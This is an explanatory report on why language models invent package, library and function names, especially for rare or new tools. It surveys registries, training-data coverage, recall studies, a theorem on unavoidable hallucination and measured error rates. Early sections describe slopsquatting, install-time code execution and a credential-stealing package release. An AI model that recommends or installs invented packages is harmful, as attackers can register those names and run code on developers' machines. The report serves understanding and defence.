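# Why Language Models Invent Tools and Libraries in Niche Coding Tasks

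## Packages, registries and what counts as a fabricated tool

A package hallucination is a reference in a large language model's output to a software package that did not exist in the public registry when the model wrote it. These models learn from a great deal of source code, and developers now leave much of their routine programming to them. Most packages that the models name are real, and the invented ones look much the same. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks for Python code to make a password safe to store. The answer relies on `securehashlib`, a sensible name for a package that nobody had published.

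### Packages and registries

Most programs reuse code that somebody else has written, for tasks such as resizing images or reading spreadsheets. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) describes a module as a chunk of code that does a particular job, often in its own file, and a package as a collection of related modules. Developers also call packages libraries, and Rust users call them crates. A registry is a public catalogue from which anyone can install packages by name. The main registries are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust.

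According to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), PyPI held about 857,000 package names and npm about 4.2 million in July 2026. Anyone with an email address can add a package for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package.

To get a package, a developer types a command such as `pip install numpy`. The installer, pip, looks up that name on PyPI, downloads the package and any others it depends on, and puts them where Python programs on the machine can find them. If PyPI has no package of that name, the command fails with an error and does no harm. If it has one, pip downloads it, no matter who published it.

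Installing a package can also run its publisher's code immediately. According to pip's *Secure installs*, an install by default involves running arbitrary code from the packages it fetches. Some Python packages come as source distributions, which the user's machine has to build. The build runs the publisher's Python code with the user's permissions, before any program has used the package, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. Others come as wheels, ready-made archives that pip only has to unpack. Wheels run nothing at install time, but according to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*, a wheel may depend on a package that exists only as source, which then has to be built. pip can refuse source distributions altogether, but the user has to ask for this.

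npm used to run install scripts automatically as well. Since version 12, which came out in July 2026, it runs a dependency's scripts only if the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A package's ordinary code still runs when a program loads it. In Python an attacker may not even have to wait for that. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a malicious release of the package litellm, from March 2026, whose payload ran every time Python started and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server.

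Attackers can therefore exploit invented names through slopsquatting, which means registering a name that models tend to invent so that people or agents who trust the model install the attacker's code. A coding agent is a model that can run commands, so it can install a package without a person typing its name. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It combines "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering likely misspellings of popular names.

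### Install names and import names

A developer installs a package once and then loads it in each program with an import line. The two steps can use different names. Pillow, a popular Python package for working with images, is an example:

```
pip install Pillow
from PIL import Image
```

The first line goes into the terminal and the second into the program. Pillow began as a fork (an independent continuation) of an older library, PIL, and its developers kept the old import name so that existing programs would still work. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains this history and warns that PyPI enforces no relationship between install names and import names, so a reader who sees `import foo` and types `pip install foo` may get an unintended or even malicious package.

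The mismatch also makes inventions hard to count, because a correct import line can look like a reference to a missing package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore decided not to take package names from import lines. Churilov did, and later had to correct the results. An early version of that study listed 121 Python names that all five tested models seemed to invent, but 26 of them later turned out to come only from correct import lines.

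### How a model comes by a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Microsoft and the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka both describe this loop in introductory guides. The scores come from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The model produces package names the same way as any other text. It might write `securehashlib` as "secure", then "hash", then "lib", because each is a likely continuation of the text before it, even if nothing has ever had that name. The model generates the name without checking a registry. Producing a name from the weights alone is called recall from memory, whether the recall succeeds or fails.

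A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which was released on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. Neither model's training data includes packages that first appeared in July 2026. The gap between the end of the training data and the model's use is wider for older models. Anthropic still offered Claude Haiku 4.5 in September 2026, nineteen months after February 2025, and describes that model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to the earlier date.

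A tool can also be older than the cutoff and still appear rarely in the training data. The table below shows ten tools in a hypothetical training set, with a million mentions of tools in total.

| Tool | Mentions | Share of all mentions | Separate projects or pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 600,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| B | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 10% | 22,000 |
| D | 50,000 | 5% | 9,000 |
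| E | 25,000 | 2.5% | 6,000 |
| F | 12,000 | 1.2% | 2,500 |
| G | 8,000 | 0.8% | 12 |
| H | 4,000 | 0.4% | 1,100 |
| I | 900 | 0.09% | 300 |
| J | 100 | 0.01% | 4 |

Three tools account for 90% of the mentions, and the bottom five together account for 2.5%. The long tail is the many tools that each appear rarely. A count of mentions alone can mislead. Tool G has twice as many mentions as H, but they come from only a dozen places, perhaps because a few projects repeat the same lines. Coverage includes both columns, how often a tool appears in the training data and in how many different contexts.

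### Four kinds of mistake

Not all bad code from a model contains an invention, and there are different kinds of invention. One kind is a nonexistent package, such as `securehashlib`. A Python program that tries to import one stops with a ModuleNotFoundError. The same error appears when a real package isn't installed, so the only way to tell whether the package exists is to check the registry.

Whether a registered package counts as hallucinated can also depend on when it was registered. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if its publisher first registered it after the model's cutoff, because the model could not have learned of it. Churilov instead compares the package's creation date with the time of the answer, to reflect what a developer would have found in the registry then. A package that appeared between the cutoff and the answer is therefore hallucinated under Krishna's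 rule but real under Churilov's.

An API hallucination occurs when a model calls a function or option that a real package does not have. A package's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and options it offers to other programs. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example `np.linear_regression`. NumPy, a well-known Python package usually shortened to `np`, has no function of that name. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) match such cases to the errors that Python raises, typically an AttributeError or ImportError for a missing function and a TypeError for a missing option. The match is loose because other mistakes, such as adding a number to a piece of text, also raise a TypeError.

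Sometimes the name belongs to a real package that does something else. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for suspicious package names and ran it on several hundred answers. About half of the names it flagged did exist on PyPI, including `tabula`, though the well-known project is `tabula-py`. A developer who installs `tabula` sees no error and gets the wrong software. This is not a package hallucination, because the name exists in the registry. However, the one-half figure probably overstates the share of wrong recommendations, because the detector also took names from import lines. The name it flagged most often, 36 times, was `pil`, and PIL is correct in an import line.

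Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate ordinary bugs from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is a bug, since the algorithm is real and the repair is small. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the programmer has to replace the import itself. The test is harder to apply when a model picks a real function that suits some other purpose. Dasu and colleagues treat this as a bug if the function could meet the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Judges may well disagree about such cases, but there is much less room for disagreement about a missing package.

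### Natural and induced inventions

In the password example, the developer named no package and the model supplied one. Krishna and colleagues call this a natural hallucination. They call it induced when the request contains the nonexistent name and the model accepts it. Researchers plant such names to test whether a model flags them. In one prompt, Dasu and colleagues ask for the Rust crate `serde_ultra` to convert data into JSON. Nobody has published that crate, but `serde` is real and can do the conversion. A model passes if it points this out and uses `serde`, and fails if it imports `serde_ultra`.

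Natural and induced hallucination rates measure different things. In an induced test, the experimenter plants the made-up name, so a failure does not show which names the model would have invented by itself. It also does not show how often everyday requests go wrong. Krishna and colleagues found induced hallucinations at nearly twice the rate of natural ones.

### Two ways of counting

Researchers also divide by different things. The mention-level rate is the share of all package references in a model's output that are hallucinated. The generation-level rate is the share of all answers that contain at least one hallucinated package. Suppose a model gives five short answers:

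| Answer | Packages named | Hallucinated |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (the model declines) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 |

The mention-level rate is 3/10, or 30%. Two of the five answers contain an invention, so the generation-level rate is 2/5, or 40%. Answer 4 contains two inventions, which count separately in the mention-level rate but as one bad answer in the generation-level rate. Removing Answer 3 would raise the generation-level rate to 2/4, or 50%, and leave the mention-level rate at 30%.

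Choosing the mention-level or generation-level rate can reverse a ranking. Of the five models that Churilov compared, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest mention-level rate and the lowest generation-level rate, mainly because it declined nearly a third of the prompts. Spracklen and colleagues use "package hallucination rate" for the mention-level rate, while Krishna and colleagues use it for the generation-level rate, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

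### What "rare" means

The best-known figures on invented packages mainly cover popular tasks. They were not designed to test whether models invent most in niche tasks, where they have seen least, though this seems natural to expect. Spracklen and colleagues took some of their prompts from the most upvoted questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, under topics with more than 5,000 questions each. They derived the rest from the descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language. Churilov reused the same prompts.

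The word "rare" is ambiguous, too. A tool may have few users or appear seldom in the training data, and one can be true without the other. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked models to fetch code repositories, the online folders in which projects keep their code, from the hosting site GitHub. They gave only the project's name, so the model had to supply the owner's name to complete the address. For recent projects on GitHub's trending list, the models named the wrong owner for 92% of the repositories. Those projects were popular but new to the models. Conversely, a library that hardly anyone uses today may still appear in many old tutorials. Are rare tasks the worst case, then, and if so, is that because the tools have few users or because they appear seldom in the training data?

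## How often a fact must appear in training data before a model recalls it

The more often a fact appears in a language model's training data, the more reliably the model recalls it. Researchers have found this for facts as different as poets' birthplaces and the titles of academic papers. The number of appearances needed depends on the size of the model, how many different wordings the fact appears in, and how much else the model has to learn. Most of the experiments concern general knowledge, not software, but a model learns package names through the same training.

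### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to quiz questions with their training data. For each question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The count is rough because many of these documents don't fully answer the question. When the researchers read one for each of 300 questions, 33% contained the full answer and another 27% contained something useful.

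In one test, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained around 10,000.

People who were given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers.

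Accuracy also depended on the subject and the answer appearing together. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with how often the training data mentioned either one alone. If packages work the same way, a model could be trained on thousands of dependency lists that include a package's name and still not connect the name with what the package does.

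### Exposure and capacity

Web text is too messy to show exactly how many times a model must see a fact to recall it, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on nothing but generated biographies of imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li measured in bits how much the models had learned. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so identifying one university among the 300 in the data takes a little over eight bits.

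The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. The main dataset had 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the wording of a fact usually varied between appearances.

These figures measure how much a model can store in total when all its facts appear equally often, so they don't mean that a fact has to appear 1,000 times. A hundred exposures were enough as long as the facts added up to no more than about 1 bit per parameter. At the higher figure of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

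Real training data also contains a lot of junk text, which hurts recall of rare facts most. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact had 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each had 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2.

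Recall also depends on when a fact appears and how it is worded. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training data. Each appearance slightly improved the model's knowledge of a fact, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. In another study that *Facts in Stats* describes, models could learn to answer questions about a fact only if they had first been trained on several different phrasings of it. A measure of coverage therefore has to include the number of contexts in which a fact appears as well as the number of mentions.

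### What larger models change

Larger models recall more rare facts, but they still do much better on common ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The task is a lot like naming packages, since the model has to produce a name that anyone can look up in a catalogue. An automated service checked whether the works existed and whether the details were right, and a second model judged whether they were relevant. As a stand-in for how common a topic was in the training data, the researchers used the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 models of known size, the following formula fitted the scores best:

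```
score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)
```

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. According to this formula, a model has to be about twice as large to score as well on a topic that is ten times rarer. The fit is fairly loose, accounting for 60% of the variation in scores, and Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data.

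The largest model of known size in the study was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues calculated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match people on questions with few relevant documents. The two estimates concern different tasks, and both extrapolate far beyond the models the researchers tested, so I would not rely on either number.

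The smallest models failed in a distinctive way, by repeating the same book or surname. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B named an author called Smith on all 24 topics. When these models could not recall a reference, they filled in the standard format with common names.

A model sometimes fails to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to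 answer immediately. When they could reason first, the failures fell to 11–12%.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much of the trouble with rare facts comes from recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the most-viewed fifth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled immediately, out of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Gain in recall from reasoning first | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

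Recent large models have often learned the rare facts they fail to recall, at least for facts on Wikipedia, so the low accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found on rare facts does not by itself show that a model never learned them. But Wikipedia is a prominent source that developers probably favour when they choose training data, and page views measure readers' interest, not the number of training documents. A model may not have stored anything about an obscure package that has only a registry page and a short description.

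Calderon and colleagues also found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Package documentation usually gives the name first and then the purpose, while a developer starts with the purpose and wants the name. This reversal may make models less likely to recall the right package.

Larger models may also be harder to correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict something the model has memorised, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Models were more likely to give the memorised answer if they were larger or if the subject was more common, though model families differed a lot.

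### The share of facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a model must invent facts even if its training data contains no errors. The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts, such as a stranger's birthday.

The argument uses the seen-once share, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples. This share estimates how often the next example will contain a fact missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if many birthdays in a collection appear only once, the collection probably missed many others. The unavoidable errors concern the facts missing from the data.

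The result also depends on calibration. Here, a language model is calibrated if it produces statements about as often as similar statements occur in real text. Suppose 5% of the birthday statements in real text concern people who are missing from the training data. About 5% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will then combine a person and date in a way that the training data didn't. The model can't distinguish the true combinations from the false ones, and far more of the possible combinations are false, so nearly all of that 5% will be wrong.

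Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". They showed that, with a probability of at least 99%,

```
error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

The terms are as follows:

- N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response.
- s is the seen-once share, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
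- W is the number of plausible wrong answers to a question, taking the question that has the fewest. A birthday has 364, which makes 2/W about 0.5%.
- (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training data. It becomes small when N is very large.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take every answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/W. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives these answers and how often they really occur in the kind of text it learned from.

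The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer besides "I don't know", and that this answer is drawn at random from the plausible ones, independently of every other question. It also assumes that the training examples are all true and that later questions come from the same source. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contains falsehoods. The limit is nearly as high as it could be, because they describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most s plus a small allowance for chance.

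Calibration is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If such a model were miscalibrated in this sense, simply rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

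More training text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the 2023 result stops guaranteeing any errors once the training set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoided this limitation by also assuming that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to come up.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on facts about films and varied the seen-once share from 0% to 100%. The share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is only half the rise in the seen-once share, but miscalibration also rose, and the formula subtracts it.

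They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies, and again the models made fewer false statements when a smaller share of the facts appeared only once. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In one case, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In GPT-2 models, repetition helped only when it came early, and it cut false statements by 8–10%. The experiments support the link between facts seen once and invention, although the models were small and old and the facts were unusually tidy.

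### A worked example with 1,000 tools

Suppose a model's training data mentions 1,000 tools, 200 of them only once, and each mention answers a question about which tool does a certain job. The formula divides by the number of mentions, not the number of tools, so it doesn't imply that the model must get 20% of such questions wrong. If the other 800 tools have 3,800 mentions in total, there are 4,000 mentions overall, and the seen-once share is 200/4,000, or 5%.

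So about 5% of new questions from the same source should be about a tool outside the 1,000. A calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong, even if it has memorised every tool in its training data.

That 5% is only an estimate. The theorem can't guarantee it with only 4,000 mentions, because the allowance for luck is then 134%, far larger than the other terms. The table below compares this case with one in which every count is 5,000 times larger. That gives 5 million tools, about as many names as PyPI and npm have combined. Both columns assume 1,000 plausible wrong names per question and perfect calibration.

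| | 1,000 tools | 5 million tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tools seen once | 200 | 1 million |
| Mentions (N) | 4,000 | 20 million |
| Seen-once share (s) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong-answer term (2/W) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Allowance for luck | 134% | 3.0% |
| Miscalibration (δ) | 0% | 0% |
| Guaranteed minimum error rate | none | 1.8% |

This error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it appears in the training data, where popular tools dominate. A developer who works mainly with obscure tools will ask more often about tools absent from that data, and can expect a higher error rate.

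### From birthdays to package names

Package names are less arbitrary than birthdays. Suppose a company called Acme publishes a Python package for its service, and naming conventions leave only four plausible names, such as `acme-client` and `acme-sdk`. Three of them are wrong, so 2/W is 67% and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. A model that guesses at random may still be wrong three times out of four.

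Kalai and Vempala limit their argument to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from a pattern. One of their examples is what somebody had for lunch and where, but they exclude people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit. Some package names also follow patterns that a model can learn, while others are closer to arbitrary. For example, nobody could infer the name Pillow from knowing that the package edits images.

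Many programming tasks also have several right answers. A model that has to read a spreadsheet can correctly name a popular package without having seen any of the obscure ones. The theorem fits best when only one package will do, for example to control a particular laboratory instrument, so niche tasks cause trouble mainly when they require an obscure package.

It is also unclear how many packages appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala doubted that their argument explains invented academic references, because even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Similarly, a package may have a registry page, a code repository and documentation. If most packages in the training data appear several times, the share seen only once is low, and so is the minimum error rate the theorem implies. Mistakes about those packages would then come from limited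 capacity or failed recall, which larger models and reasoning can reduce.

No amount of reasoning can recall the name of a package that was missing from the training data, and the formula has no term for model size. The theorem also assumes a world that doesn't change, but registries keep growing. The seen-once share omits packages that appear after the cutoff, so it will tend to understate how many the model has never seen.

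Even then, the model could avoid inventing names by giving the right name for every tool it has seen and saying "I don't know" about the rest. It would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would say "I don't know" more often than its training text does. In the example with 1,000 tools, δ would be about 5%, which cancels out the seen-once share. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. Developers train models further before releasing them, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-trained model should end up poorly calibrated in this sense. Released models still guess, partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

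## Measured error rates for common, rare and recent tools

Language models make many more mistakes with rarely used functions than with common ones. The clearest evidence comes from a test on cloud computing services. There is less evidence for whole packages because the two largest studies took their prompts from popular topics. Models make the most errors with new tools, even widely used ones.

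### Rare functions in well-known packages

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) introduces 622 short Python tasks that use one of two cloud services, Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Amazon and Microsoft publish Python packages for controlling these services. Some functions in the packages are common in public code and others are rare, so a model may know a package well but have seen almost no examples of the function it needs.

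The researchers counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of source code for training models. They called a function common if it appeared more than 100 times and rare if it appeared 10 times or fewer.

Each task is an unfinished program. It imports the right package, connects to the service and describes the next step in a comment, so the model only has to write one function call. The call is valid if it names the right function and gives it an acceptable set of arguments (the values in the brackets). The published percentages imply 205 tasks with common functions, 150 with functions between common and rare, and 267 with rare ones. The table shows the share of valid calls for five of the twelve models.

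| Model | Common (over 100) | Middle (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 79.0% | 22.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 88.8% | 52.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

All twelve models did worst on rare functions. The function counts come from The Stack v2, which StarCoder2 was trained on, so StarCoder2 provides the most direct test of coverage. The researchers could not see the other models' training data, so they used The Stack v2 as a stand-in.

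Model size helped most in the middle group. From the smallest to the largest DeepSeekCoder model, the share of valid calls rose by 11 percentage points for common functions, 47 for the middle group and 30 for rare ones. General programming skill mattered less. GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and DeepSeekCoder 33B solved 52%, but their scores on rare functions were only four points apart.

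Of GPT-4o's 164 failures on rare functions, 87 named a function that does not exist, 55 gave the right function the wrong arguments, and 22 used a real function that does something else. This means GPT-4o invented a function in about 33% of the rare tasks. It failed for any reason in only 6% of the tasks with common functions, so it invented functions at least five times as often on the rare tasks.

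In one task, the comment described getting the "latest upgrade details" of a deployment, and the model CodeGemma 7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. Azure's function for this is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented name follows the wording of the comment and would be a reasonable name for the function.

Jain and colleagues tried to make the groups equally difficult by choosing functions with a similar spread of required arguments. They did not match the groups on how easy the names are to guess, so the rare functions may also have had less guessable names. Their counts are rough because they searched for function names in any file that seemed to concern AWS or Azure. If two AWS services have functions with the same name, the count probably combines them.

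The rare group also mixes older functions that hardly anyone uses with functions that were too new to appear much in The Stack v2. One published example required a function that AWS had only recently released. The results therefore show the effect of low coverage, but not whether it came from low use or newness. These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 94% to 39%.

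### Private code

Functions in a company's private code are an extreme case, because public training data should not contain them. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. Half of the snippets called functions from outside libraries, and half called functions that Huawei's developers had written for the project. CodeLlama 7B and 13B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 6.7B had to supply the calls.

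On average, the models got 12.75% of the library calls wrong and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. These figures cover misused functions and wrong arguments as well as invented functions. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones, which makes sense if the function names were not in the training data.

The test of cloud functions also included the two DeepSeek-Coder models, which failed on 11–21% of common functions and 87–95% of rare ones. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but for these small models a function with ten or fewer appearances seems to have been about as hard as one with none.

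Chen and colleagues attribute the low error rate for libraries to how often they appear in training data, although they did not count how often each one appeared. In the basic test the models saw only the snippet, without the rest of the project, so a programmer new to Huawei would also have had to guess. The models still got 44% of the project-specific calls wrong when the prompt listed valid functions, so lack of knowledge was not the only problem. All four models are small and old, and newer ones may use such a list much better.

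### The 2024 study of invented packages

Both of these experiments tested functions. The usual starting point for whole packages is a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They chose 16 models, mostly from the top of a coding leaderboard in January 2024. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript and two wrote only Python, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

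Spracklen and colleagues collected package names in three ways. They searched the answers for install commands, which appeared in 7% of them. They also asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages would be useful for the original task. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these references were hallucinated. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2%, and the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, but that figure covers only Python. The published counts for both languages together give 3.76%.

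The method may have raised the rates. For the question about useful packages, the instructions required the response to begin with a package name. Some prompts were conceptual Stack Overflow questions that needed no code or packages, so a model that followed the instructions had to name a package even when none was needed.

Models that named a wider range of packages also tended to have higher hallucination rates. The models with lower rates may have kept to well-known packages, while the others suggested more obscure ones. But each new invented name also adds to the count of distinct packages, which may explain part of the correlation.

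In *Package Hallucinations*, an article about the study, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted to cover "more niche and obscure subjects" as well as popular questions. Some prompts do sound obscure, including one about an optimisation method called Fuzzy Self-Tuning PSO. But half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, using the 20 most upvoted questions for each period in each of only 240 large topics. For the other half, the model Llama 2 70B turned descriptions of popular packages into programming requests.

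This second half drew on just under 10,000 packages per language. PyPI had about 573,000 packages at the time and npm about 5.1 million, so the prompts covered the most popular 1.7% of PyPI and 0.2% of npm. Some prompts also named the package. One asked for code that "imports the PyGlove library", so the model did not have to recall the name.

A made-up example shows how little such a sample can reveal about niche tasks. Suppose a model names one package per answer and invents 4% of the names on popular tasks and 30% on niche ones. If 2% of the prompts are niche, the overall rate is

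```
0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30% = 4.5%
```

The model's higher error rate on niche tasks raises the overall rate by only half a point, from 4% to 4.5%. That difference is easy to overlook, but a developer who did only niche work would get an invented name in 30% of answers.

### The same prompts in 2026

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces the earlier package lists with checks against the live registries. A name counts as missing only if two separate checks fail to find it in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. The new checks and the removal of correct import names together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

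The table shows the corrected rates. "Questions" are the Stack Overflow prompts, and "descriptions" are the prompts Llama 2 wrote from package descriptions. All columns except the second give mention-level rates.

| Model | All prompts | Answers with an invention | Questions before 2023 | Questions from 2023 | Descriptions before 2023 | Descriptions from 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
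| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.03% | 3.46% | 3.79% | 4.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 2.00% | 2.56% | 4.56% | 5.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 2.67% | 3.04% | 5.37% | 6.15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.68% | 4.15% | 4.97% | 5.70% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 1.52% | 1.82% | 5.37% | 6.28% |

The mention-level rates run from 3.63% to 5.02%, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 falls within the range of the others, so the large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared in this group. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight small and mid-sized models on several programming languages. Hallucination rates were lower in the larger models, falling from 39% to 21% for DeepSeek, 38% to 18%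 for Gemma and 48% to 28% for Qwen.

The 2024 and 2026 error rates do not show whether the best models improved, because the two methods sample different behaviour and either could give the higher rate for the same model. Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines and did not ask the follow-up questions used in the 2024 method. This yielded about 0.7 package references per answer, while the 2024 method yielded almost four per code sample.

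Some settings may also have made the new models look worse. Neither Claude model used extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason first helps it recall rare facts from Wikipedia, and it may also help with package names. But the prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates.

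All five models had higher error rates on prompts from package descriptions than on Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests that these synthetic prompts differ more from the models' training data. That would fit a coverage effect, since each synthetic prompt is based on a particular package, while many Stack Overflow questions need only very common packages.

However, the 2024 study used the same prompts and mostly found the opposite. Stack Overflow questions had the higher rate for 15 of the 16 models in Python and for all 14 in JavaScript, possibly because the follow-up questions made models name packages even when a Stack Overflow question required none. The difference between the two kinds of prompt depends too much on the models or the method to be good evidence about rare packages.

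Mismatches between import names and package names may still inflate the measured error rates, especially for rare packages. Churilov's table for recognising these mismatches covers only about 1,157 names, so the checker can count a correct import of a less common package as an invention.

### Topics from 2023

Both studies also let us compare older and newer subjects. Spracklen and colleagues split each half of their prompts into one set with questions and packages that were popular in 2023 and another with those that were popular earlier. They expected more inventions in the 2023 set because models were less likely to have seen those subjects in training.

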